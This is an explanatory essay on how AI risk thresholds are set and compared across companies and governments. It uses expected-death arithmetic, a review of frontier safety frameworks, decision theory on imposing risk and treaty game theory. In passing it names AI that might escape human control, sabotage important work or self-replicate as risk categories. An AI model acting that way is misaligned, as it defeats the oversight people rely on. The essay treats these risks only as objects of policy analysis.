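How much risk a capability threshold allows depends on what happens outside the laboratory. For a model that terrorists might misuse, a simple calculation is:

expected deaths a year = added chance of success × attempts a year × deaths per success

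An attacker's added chance of success with the model's help measures the model's ability. The calculation counts only attempts that get past the developer's safeguards. It also works for a model that might escape human control, with the model's own attempts in place of the attackers'.

Suppose three governments adopt the same capability threshold, which bars developers from releasing any model that raises an attacker's chance of making a working biological weapon by more than 1 percentage point. The table uses invented numbers to show what each government would expect from a model exactly at the threshold.

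| Government's assumptions | Added chance of success | Attempts a year | Deaths per success | Extra attacks | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 |
| Middling | 1% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 200 years | 50 |
| Pessimistic | 1% | 2 | 100,000 | 1 in 50 years | 2,000 |

The three governments would run the same tests and approve the same models. But going by each government's own estimates, the pessimistic one would be accepting 2,000 times as many deaths as the optimistic one. If all three wanted to limit expected deaths to 50 a year, the optimistic government could raise the threshold to 50 percentage points, while the pessimistic one would have to lower it to 0.025.

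A threshold can also become less strict without anyone rewriting it. If twice as many groups start trying to make weapons, a model at the threshold becomes twice as dangerous. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that ten of the twelve companies they assessed said little or nothing in their frameworks about monitoring such changes.

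### What the current rules cover

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published new rules in 2026. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to comply with European and Californian law. The company sorts models' abilities into three tiers for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It says it considers the scale and probability of harm, but does not say what probability it would accept.

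OpenAI's definition of severe harm in that framework includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The company sets a much higher bar in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which remains the basis of its own safety practices. Stelling and colleagues note that severe harm there means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

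Because of the words "single incident", the thresholds cover catastrophic harm more readily than diffuse harm. A model that contributed to 51 deaths in one attack would clearly meet the lower threshold, but one that contributed to 5,000 deaths in 5,000 separate accidents might not.

If OpenAI's tests can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company may treat the model as having crossed it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI's rule is a cautious way to handle uncertainty about what a model can do, but the company would still have to judge how likely anyone is to misuse the ability and how much of that risk to accept.

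Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is concerned with the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. It sets separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for new ones, for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and for AI that automates research. Some of these thresholds are quite precise. Anthropic would consider research automated if, for example, AI appeared to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

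Its standard for harm is much vaguer. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Readers could disagree about whether a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 900 is significant. Anthropic also promises to publish reports every three to six months on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is the comparison in the formula V − b × R (benefit minus weighted risk), but without numbers.

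Google's rules make clearer what it would give up for safety. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a model that could greatly help hackers, because AI can also automate defences and stronger security would slow innovation. For a model that could fully replace its AI researchers, Google recommends much stricter security even though this would slow innovation, but adds that the whole industry would have to adopt it.

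The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives companies a way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must define what risk they will accept and include a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin must account for abilities that improve after testing, abilities that the tests miss, and safeguards that fail. Companies may express their risk estimates as probabilities or in words such as "moderate".

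Safety margins can conceal different attitudes to risk. Suppose two companies both limit annual risk to 1 in 10,000, but one releases a model only if its estimate is a third of that limit or less, in case the estimate is wrong. In practice, its limit is 1 in 30,000. A company that used no margin but gave danger three times as much weight would release the same models.

California requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. But if a company's framework doesn't state an acceptable probability of harm, the state can't fine the company for exceeding one. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, drafted a template framework based mainly on the European code and partly on the Californian law, but warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

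China's Cyberspace Administration issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework covers everyday harms such as illegal content, and also help with weapons and loss of control. It grades risks by how capable a system is and by where and how widely people use it, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability of harm.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a separate framework with red and yellow lines. A red line marks a risk great enough that a developer should suspend development, deployment or both. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied these lines to recent models in seven areas, including hacking, weapons, manipulation and self-replication, and found that no model crossed a red line.

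Most models crossed the yellow line for manipulation. OpenAI and Google still call their approaches to manipulation exploratory, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Manipulation can cause harm by influencing many people a little, which is hard to detect by testing one model in a laboratory.

| Rules | Main harms covered | Who decides | Acceptable probability |
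|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Hacking, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Company leaders; a board committee can overrule them | None given |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | None given |
| Google, April 2026 | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated research, loss of control | An internal body | None given |
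| EU code, 2025 | Hacking, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Each company, under EU supervision | No common figure |
| Californian law, 2025 | Catastrophes, such as mass deaths or very large losses | Each company, subject to fines | None given |
| Chinese framework 2.0, 2025 | Everyday harms, weapons, loss of control | Developers and users, following official guidance | None given |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | Seven areas, including deception and self-replication | Developers that adopt the lines | None reported |

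### What companies have left undefined

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that followed the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

The companies did especially badly at defining how much risk they would tolerate. None combined the severity of a harm with its probability. xAI, for example, defined severe misuse as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from terrorism, but did not state what probability of this it would accept. No company explained how it had chosen its tolerance, and hardly any mentioned outside advice. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as stopping 99 per cent of attempts to trick the model.

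These scores measure only what companies published, and a company may keep a number private. The standards are also demanding for a young industry, which lacks the decades of accident records that airlines have. Some of the frameworks have since changed, including Anthropic's, but the new versions from Anthropic and Google still don't specify an acceptable probability, and neither does OpenAI's new framework.

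Some companies have made their limits less precise. Google's definition of a dangerous acceleration in AI research once included an example, twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. Google later dropped the number and referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Another problem, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is that companies usually judge each kind of risk separately. Suppose a model poses ten independent risks, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year. A company might accept each one, even though the chance of at least one disaster that year is almost 1 in 100. Adding the risks together is harder when one threatens lives, another money and a third privacy. Companies have not agreed on how to combine such risks, or on whether a single unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release.

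Ziosi and colleagues also warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly where uncertainty is high and many harms have no price. This applies to V − b × R too. The formula can help identify where people disagree, but a government that simply filled in its best guesses could become far too confident in the result.

### How marginal risk hides the baseline

A developer can count only a model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what already exists, rather than its total risk. Marginal risk depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous models or competitors' models.

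OpenAI assesses whether a model could help beginners make biological or chemical weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Google defines dangerous levels of misuse by comparison with a world without generative AI. When deciding whether to release a model that has reached such a level, Google also considers whether rivals already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. A model that is dangerous by the first of Google's comparisons can therefore be acceptable by the second.

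Suppose the chance of a major attack is 100 in a million a year without AI, and each new model raises it by 20 per cent over the one before. After ten models, it is 619 in a million, about six times the chance without AI. A regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor, and approved a 20 per cent rise each time, would have allowed this sixfold risk without ever having decided to accept it.

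A stricter version of the same idea would prevent this. European transport regulators use the principle that a new system may introduce no more risk than the best existing ones. A regulator who applied it to these ten models would have rejected the first one.

There is a good argument for using competitors as the baseline. If a careful company withdraws a model and its users switch to an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, the world may become more dangerous. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its main rivals have strong protections, though it says it might also pause in others.

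However, every company can make this argument. If ten companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, even though withdrawing all ten could remove most of the danger.

Anthropic has adopted some safeguards against misuse of the marginal-risk argument. It promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These steps make the choice of baseline easier to see, but they don't limit how far the total risk can rise.

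### How far experts disagree

Even if regulators agreed on a baseline and an acceptable probability of catastrophe, they would struggle to tell whether a model met the limit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded.

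For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why they disagreed. One group consisted of AI specialists worried about catastrophe, and the other of sceptics, mainly forecasters with good records on other subjects. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Both groups had changed their estimates only slightly.

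The institute chose people because they disagreed, so two governments' advisers might disagree less than they did. The question also covered all AI for the rest of the century. Experts may agree more about whether one model would help a beginner make a known poison, since they can test that directly.

### Does attitude or probability matter more?

Disagreements about probability can be much larger than the measured differences in attitudes to risk. In Weber and Hsee's study, for example, the weights students gave to risk differed between countries by a factor of at most 2.4.

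To compare the two kinds of disagreement, suppose a model has a benefit V of 10 and might cause a disaster with a severity of 1,000. The risk R is 1 if the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent, and 100 if the chance is 10 per cent. The table shows V − b × R for two governments, where b is the weight each gives to danger and one government's b is three times the other's.

| | Chance of disaster 0.1% | Chance of disaster 10% |
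|---|---|---|
| Tolerant government, b = 1 | 10 − 1 = +9 | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| Strict government, b = 3 | 10 − 3 = +7 | 10 − 300 = −290 |

Although their attitudes to risk differ threefold, both governments release the model if they believe the lower probability and refuse it if they believe the higher one.

The difference in attitude would split the governments if the benefit were closer to the risk. With a benefit of 2 and an agreed chance of 0.1 per cent, the tolerant government calculates a net benefit of +1 and the strict one −1. A threefold difference in attitude splits the governments only if the benefit is between one and three times the risk as the tolerant government weighs it. A hundredfold difference in probability splits two equally tolerant governments whenever the benefit is between one and 100 times the lower estimate of risk. If benefits are spread evenly on a logarithmic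 scale, so that a value between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100, the difference in probability will split governments about four times as often as the difference in attitude, because log 100 is 4.2 times log 3.

Attitude may matter more in practice than this calculation suggests. A developer that must add safeguards until its model passes has a reason to stop once the model does. Many models could then end up close to the limit, where attitude determines whether a model passes. The strict government would want safeguards that cut the risk to a third of what the tolerant government allows.

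Attitudes to catastrophe can also differ by much more than a factor of three. Under an F-N criterion like the Dutch one, each death in an accident that kills 100 people can count 100 times as much as the death in an accident that kills one. If one government used that weighting and another counted all deaths equally, their attitudes would differ about as much as the forecasters' probabilities do.

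### Letting attitudes inform a threshold

Suppose a tolerant country would accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a given AI disaster, a moderate country 1 in 30,000 and a strict country 1 in 90,000. They could deal with the difference in several ways.

One option is to agree on a single global number, say 1 in 30,000. Companies would know what to aim for, and no country could attract them with a laxer limit. But the number would suit only the moderate country. The tolerant country would lose models it wanted, and the strict one would have to accept three times as much risk as it would choose. As with chemical plants, the countries would also need a shared method of estimating risk, and for AI they would need a shared baseline too.

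Another possibility is a common floor, a minimum level of protection that each country can exceed. All three would refuse models with a risk above 1 in 10,000, and the strict country could keep its own limit of 1 in 90,000. This works well for harm that stays in the country where people use the model. If an AI system gives patients bad medical advice, a country that refuses to license it protects its own patients.

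National limits are much less useful against harm that crosses borders. If a tolerant country lets a company publish a model's weights, attackers anywhere can use them against a stricter one. The stricter country would lose the model's benefits by banning it at home but still face much of the risk.

Governments could also require developers to publish sensitivity tests, which show how a decision changes with the assumptions behind it. For example, a developer's best estimate of the risk might be 1 in 50,000 a year, while outside experts' estimates range from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 5,000.

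| | Risk is 1 in 500,000 | Risk is 1 in 50,000 | Risk is 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant country (limit 1 in 10,000) | Release | Release | Refuse |
| Moderate country (limit 1 in 30,000) | Release | Release | Refuse |
| Strict country (limit 1 in 90,000) | Release | Refuse | Refuse |

The countries disagree only if the middle estimate is right. If better tests showed that the risk was 1 in 500,000 or 1 in 5,000, they would all make the same decision without changing their attitudes to risk. If the tests confirmed 1 in 50,000, the strict country would have to bargain for extra safeguards.

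The objection to sensitivity tests is that they don't set a limit. When estimates span a hundredfold range, a company can cite one that would permit release, and its critics can cite one that would rule it out. A company that chose the range itself could also leave out the most alarming estimates. Regulators could have independent experts choose the range, but the regulators would still have to decide which estimate to act on.

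The three countries could settle the clearest cases with a common floor, agreeing to refuse any model whose lowest credible estimate of risk was above 1 in 10,000. This rule would stop only models that even the optimists thought too dangerous. The model in the table would easily pass, so each country would still have to apply its own limit to it.

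## Whose attitude to risk should count when harm crosses borders

Suppose the tolerant country lets a company publish the weights of a model that carries a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of disaster. That risk is well within the country's own limit but almost twice what its strict neighbour accepts. The neighbour could ban the model at home, but this would do little to protect its people, who had no say in the release.

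When two neighbouring countries disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, one has to live with the other's attitude to risk. If the more cautious country could stop the release, the more tolerant one would have a complaint too, because it would lose the model's benefits to satisfy its neighbour.

### Correcting beliefs and respecting attitudes

The two countries should first check that they disagree about attitudes to risk. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, point out that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. Better tests can therefore settle a dispute about how large the risk is, but not one about how much risk to accept.

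Relying on evidence doesn't mean deferring to whichever side has more experts. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson notes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that experts have been wrong before, and that for other people the chance of another mistake may be a large part of the risk. Suppose the developer's experts estimate a risk of 1 in a million. If the neighbour thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that they are right and a 1 per cent chance that their method is flawed and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, it should put the risk at about 11 in a million.

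*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a survey of the debate, says that whether we should respect attitudes to risk depends partly on what those attitudes are. Suppose one treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, and another has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18. The second takes away fewer years on average (1.8), but the patient would choose the first. The doctor picks the second anyway, and the patient loses no years. The patient has lost nothing if their caution was only a way to live longer, but if they also valued being out of danger, the doctor took that away. A public that values security for its own sake therefore has a stronger complaint against a reckless neighbouring country than a public that is cautious only as a way to get other things it values.

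### When everyone agrees for contradictory reasons

Doing only what all governments agree to may not avoid the problem, since people sometimes agree only because they hold contradictory beliefs. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives the example of a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and ideas to replace a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect little traffic, which would make life easier without threatening their traditions. Mongin argues that the international organisation offering to pay for the bridge should not treat this unanimity, which he calls spurious, as a reason to build it, because one group's reason for wanting the bridge would be the other's reason for opposing it.

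Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use a duel to make the same point. Each duellist values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. Both agree to fight because each is at least 85 per cent sure he will win.

Two states could sign an AI treaty in the same way. Suppose they agree to ban "dangerous" models without defining the word. State A leads in models that design biological molecules, and state B in models that find software flaws. Each is 90 per cent sure that inspectors will apply the ban mainly to the other's speciality. A state gains 1 if it is right and loses 5 if it is wrong, so each expects

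0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4

Both sign, and each can tell its public that it has made the world safer. But only one of them can be right. If p is the probability that the ban will fall mainly on B, then

A's expected result = p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

B's expected result = (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p

The two results add up to −4 whatever the value of p. A expects to gain only if p is above five-sixths, and B only if it is below one-sixth, so no shared belief would lead both to sign. If they compromise and set p at one-half, each expects to lose 2. The winner could not compensate the loser either, since it gains only 1 and the loser needs 5, so they would have to rewrite the ban.

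Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue only that society need not endorse a unanimous choice when it depends on contradictory beliefs, not that anyone should forbid the duel. They think unanimity does carry weight when everyone agrees on the probabilities, even if they want different things. An incompletely theorized agreement, in which states support joint testing for different but compatible reasons, can meet this standard. Mongin wants people to share their reasons as well as their conclusion. That seems too strict for treaties, since countries often make good bargains because they want different things.

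Even when people agree on a probability, their combined evidence can support the opposite conclusion. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains very few white ones, and neither sees the other's ball. Each says that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so an observer should conclude that both balls are white and the total is even.

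Governments that keep their safety tests secret could agree on a risk estimate that is far too low. Suppose attackers can misuse a model only by getting past two safeguards. One government has found a way past the first and another has found a way past the second, and each thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the safeguard it hasn't broken has a flaw. Both report a 5 per cent risk. If they pooled their results, they would learn that attackers can get past both safeguards. Governments should therefore share the evidence behind their estimates before they are reassured by agreeing on a number.

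### Adding up gains or giving the worst more weight

Even if the two countries share all their evidence, they need a way to compare one country's gains with another's losses. Harsanyi (1955) argued for adding them up in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He assumed that individuals and society all maximise expected utility, the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. If society is also indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

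Harsanyi also imagined people choosing without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. Suppose a release leaves everyone in one country 6 units better off and everyone in an equally large neighbour 4 units worse off. Someone with an equal chance of being born in either country would gain 1 unit on average, so Harsanyi would approve. The obvious objection is that nobody gains 1 unit, because everyone in one country gains 6 and everyone in the other loses 4.

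The philosopher John Rawls thought that people in this position could not assign probabilities to being one person or another. He concluded that they would look only at the worst outcome, and would reject the release because of the −4. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, takes a position between the two. She argues that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, without believing them to be any more likely. For a choice with two possible outcomes, her formula is:

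value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the chance of the better outcome and r(p) is the weight the person gives to that chance. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which gives a 50 per cent chance of the better outcome a weight of only 25 per cent.

The table applies all three views to the cross-border release and to a gamble in which everyone gets the same outcome. The gamble has a 90 per cent chance of +10 and a 10 per cent chance of −50. Refusing either is worth 0.

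| | One country gains 6, the other loses 4 | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | +1 | +4 |
| Buchak, with r(p) = p² | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Rawls | −4 | −50 |

Harsanyi would accept the gamble if the chance of disaster were below about 17 per cent, and Buchak's cautious person would accept it below about 9 per cent. Someone following Rawls's rule would refuse it at any chance above zero. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects Buchak's use of Harsanyi's assumption that we should reason as if we had an equal chance of being anyone.

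### Choosing for people whose attitudes you don't know

Buchak's most useful idea for the tolerant country doesn't depend on that assumption. Buchak thinks we should choose for strangers as the most cautious reasonable person would, but follow people's own attitudes to risk when we know them. Suppose an acquaintance hurts his shoulder, and you can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice is safer but can't help as much. You might reasonably risk heat on your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him unless you know that he would take the risk.

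Buchak thinks you should still choose ice if most people would risk heat but a sizeable minority would not. Buying ice cream for a stranger is different, because most people's preference for chocolate is a fair reason to buy chocolate. Her reason is that we owe a stronger justification to people who end up badly off, and someone in intense pain has little reason to be satisfied with the reply that the gamble might have gone well.

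On this view, the tolerant country should not apply its own limit to its neighbours. Using each neighbour's average attitude to risk would not solve the problem either, because attitudes vary much more within countries than between them, and every population it endangers will include many cautious people.

Philosophers disagree about Buchak's principle. The survey *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports that Luc Bovens thinks we may be more cautious for other people than they would be for themselves, even when we know what they want. It also questions Buchak's later argument that we should choose cautiously for a stranger out of concern for how badly the stranger's life might go, since the same concern would seem to justify overruling people we know to be bold. Buchak (2026) offered several versions of the principle in a talk in July. For governments, the harder problem is deciding what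 counts as "reasonable". Buchak regards a person who never leaves home for fear of a car accident as unreasonable, but admits that nobody can draw the line precisely. A country that accepts only a 1 in 10 billion chance of an AI disaster might count as either reasonable or unreasonable.

### Consent and a fair share of the benefits

Hansson objects to adding up total risks and benefits because the total ignores who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. He starts from your right not to be exposed to risk by other people without sufficient justification. They may override that right if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. For example, your neighbour's driving endangers you, but you may drive on the same terms, and food and ambulances reach you by road.

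The strict country has no such advantage if it gets none of the model's benefits. Access to the model would help, as would compensation after an accident. An equal right to publish dangerous models would be worth little to a country with no AI companies.

Hansson's test still depends on attitudes to risk, because someone has to judge whether the system is to the neighbour's advantage. Suppose access to the model brings the neighbour a benefit of 5 and a risk of 2. Using the formula V − b × R, the tolerant country gives danger a weight of 2 and calculates that its neighbour gains 1. The neighbour gives danger a weight of 3 and calculates that it loses 1. If the purpose is to justify the risk to the neighbour, it makes sense to use the neighbour's weight. Even then, the neighbour's government may consent when some of its residents don't, and people not yet born can't consent.

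### One decision or thousands

A government that makes many similar decisions may have a reason to be less cautious than the people it serves. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks how an automated rescue centre should choose between two accidents. It can either save one person for certain at the first or go to the second, where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks this is reasonable.

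But suppose a designer has to set a policy for 100 independent choices of this kind. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the chance saves 150 on average, and the probability of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5 per cent. Thoma concludes that someone who controls enough independent choices should maximise the expected result. The designer must either copy individuals' caution, which will almost certainly let more people die, or ignore it and make choices that the people affected would reject.

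A regulator of medical AI is in much the same position as the designer. If it approves a system that advises millions of patients separately, good and bad luck will mostly average out, so it has a strong reason to look at expected deaths. This works for diffuse harm as long as the errors are independent, which they would not be if a hidden fault affected every patient.

Thoma's argument gives much less support to gambling on a catastrophe, because the loss from one global disaster doesn't average out over many releases. If the disaster is irreversible, repetition makes matters worse. After 100 independent releases, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing it, the chance that it has happened is 63 per cent. So a government could reasonably follow Harsanyi when judging the risk of faulty medical advice and Buchak when judging the risk of engineered pandemics.

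### Four ways for three countries to decide

Suppose the three countries have to make a single decision about each model. The tolerant country's limit is 1 in 10,000, the moderate one's is 1 in 30,000, and the strict one's is 1 in 90,000. The table shows what they would decide about two models under four rules. It splits the veto in two because the result depends on what a country can block.

| Rule | Resulting limit | Risk of 1 in 25,000 | Risk of 1 in 50,000 |
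|---|---|---|---|
| The strictest party decides | 1 in 90,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| The majority decides | 1 in 30,000 | Refuse | Release |
| They average their limits | About 1 in 21,000 | Release | Release |
| Each can veto a release | 1 in 90,000, unless others win its consent | Refuse, unless two countries consent | Refuse, unless the strict country consents |
| Each can veto a restriction | 1 in 10,000 | Release | Release |

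Letting the strictest party decide fits Buchak's principle best, and no country has to bear more risk than it accepts. But a single country could stop all frontier AI by setting its risk limit at zero. Countries could also exaggerate their caution to hold back a competitor. To prevent this, countries would have to negotiate the lowest risk limit that counts as reasonable.

A majority vote is harder to manipulate. The tolerant country gains nothing by pretending to accept 1 in 1,000, because the moderate country still has the deciding vote. However, two countries that share a model's benefits could outvote a third that faces only its dangers. Buchak's point about the minority who would refuse heat is stronger here, because the majority might also benefit from the decision.

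The countries could compromise by averaging their limits, but the result depends on how they average. The ordinary average of the three probabilities is about 1 in 21,000, while averaging the numbers after "1 in" gives about 1 in 43,000. With the ordinary average, the tolerant country could also loosen the shared limit to about 1 in 2,900 by claiming to accept 1 in 1,000. The survey describes a more principled version by Scharding, who argues that a public risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average attitude to risk would accept it.

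Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, required that society become more cautious when its members do, and that it follow any preference they all share. He found that if people's preferences over risk-free outcomes stay the same, society must always copy one individual's attitude to risk, so any compromise between attitudes breaks one of these requirements.

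A veto over releases comes closest to Hansson's idea of consent. It lets a strict country accept a model in return for better safeguards or a share of the benefits, which a fixed strict limit does not. But it also lets that country demand far more than its share of the risk would justify. A veto over restrictions lets the most tolerant country decide how much risk the others must accept. A treaty body that needs unanimity to act may unintentionally give that country this power, because companies can usually release models unless a government stops them.

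Vetoes can also block choices that would certainly produce more in total. Suppose a coin toss will give one of two countries 10 units and the other nothing, while a safer policy gives each 3. If both countries are cautious and weight a chance p of winning by p², each values the toss at only 2.5 and would veto it, even though it always produces 10 units in total and the safer policy produces only 6. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) discusses a dilemma of this kind from Simon Blessenohl, who argues that we must sometimes choose either an option that everyone likes less or one that is sure to turn out worse. In this case, the countries can avoid the dilemma if the winner promises to give the loser half, because each then gets 5 for certain and neither has a reason to object.

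For catastrophic harm that crosses borders, the best of these rules is probably a veto over releases. Only countries that a release would seriously endanger could use it, and only for reasons that an outside panel finds reasonable. A majority vote is good enough for diffuse harm, which is easier to observe and correct.

### When rich countries are cautious for poor ones

A rich country's caution can harm a poor one. In a hypothetical case, a model that can act as a doctor would save 500 lives a year in a rich country with plenty of doctors, and 20,000 in an equally large poor country. The same model might help someone make a new virus, with a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 100 million people, half in each country. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year in each. The rich country expects to lose 500 more lives a year than it saves, so it vetoes the release, and the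 poor country forgoes an expected net gain of 19,000 lives a year.

The two governments may have the same attitude to risk, but the poor country has more to gain, and refusing the model also puts its patients at risk. A cautious person gives most weight to the worst outcome, and someone with a treatable disease and no doctor may be more likely to die without the model than with it.

But the poor may also bear more of the harm. If the poor country had fewer hospitals and suffered 90 per cent of the deaths in a pandemic, an average of 1,800 a year, it would still be 18,200 lives better off. But if most of its people couldn't afford the model, and the model therefore saved only 1,000 lives there, the country would be 800 lives worse off. Even with full access, a catastrophe-averse government would refuse the release if it counted each death in a pandemic as 12 times as bad as a scattered death.

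Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from the vulnerability of the poor. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports Hecht's argument that we may take a risk on behalf of vulnerable people if it gives them a chance of a minimally decent life that they would otherwise lack. Jonker argues that when we don't know vulnerable people's attitudes to risk, their vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution, for example in development policy. Hecht's argument fits releasing a medical AI model that poor patients can use, while Jonker's fits releasing a model whose profits stay abroad.

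Students in poorer countries took more risks in experiments with small gambles, but rich governments can't treat this as permission to endanger people in those countries. They also shouldn't assume that blocking the release of an AI system protects those people. We don't know what those people want, but rich governments can ask their governments before deciding.

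## How treaties on AI capability can work when parties tolerate different risks

Governments that weigh risk differently can still sign the same treaty, because each of them only has to prefer the treaty to having none. Suppose the treaty is a mutual limit on capability, under which no party may build models beyond a certain level. A state has reason to join if

b × risk removed > benefit given up

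As before, b is the weight the state gives to danger. The risk removed is the state's own estimate of how much the limit lowers the chance of disaster, multiplied by how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose two states both rate the severity of a disaster at 1,000. The pessimistic state expects the limit to lower the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points and gives danger a weight of 1, so it values the limit at 0.02 × 1,000 × 1 = 20. It would lose AI benefits worth 10 under the limit. The optimistic state expects a reduction of only 0.4 percentage points and gives danger a weight of 2, so it values the limit at 0.004 × 1,000 × 2 = 8, but it would lose benefits worth 12.

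| | Pessimistic state | Optimistic state | Treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 20 − 10 = +10 | 8 − 12 = −4 | No |
| Tests convince both that the reduction is 1.2 points | 12 − 10 = +2 | 24 − 12 = +12 | Yes |
| Tests convince both that it is 0.8 points | 8 − 10 = −2 | 16 − 12 = +4 | No |
| A narrower limit gives half the protection for a quarter of the cost | 10 − 2.5 = +7.5 | 4 − 3 = +1 | Yes |
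| The pessimistic state pays the optimistic one 5 | 10 − 5 = +5 | −4 + 5 = +1 | Yes |

Better evidence doesn't always help. If the tests show that the limit reduces risk by 0.8 points, the optimistic state joins but the pessimistic one leaves. The pessimistic state cares less about danger and supported the limit only because it expected a much larger reduction. A narrower limit or a payment works without changing anyone's mind. The optimistic state would also join if its b rose above 3, but diplomats can do little about that.

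### When states agree about risk but not about each other

These calculations assume that both states keep their promises. Fear of cheating can stop two states from limiting AI even if they have the same beliefs, benefits and attitude to risk.

Suppose two identical states would each gain 5 if both held back and 0 if both raced ahead. If only one held back, it would lose 10 and the other would gain 3. Each would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too. But if q is the chance that the other complies, holding back is worth 5q − 10(1 − q) on average and racing is worth 3q, so a state should hold back only if q is above about 83 per cent. If each state thought the other was 80 per cent likely to comply, both would race, and an observer might wrongly conclude that they didn't mind the danger.

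Inspections can help even if they don't prevent cheating. If they exposed cheating early enough to cut the victim's loss from 10 to 2, each state would need to be only 50 per cent sure that the other would comply. If racing alone were worth 7 instead of 3, no amount of trust would be enough to make compliance worthwhile, and the treaty would need penalties.

Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, makes a similar case in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Wagman thinks that perfect verification is impossible and that a treaty should aim to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough for the cheater, that complying is in each party's interest.

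### Cooperating to avoid a line that nobody can see

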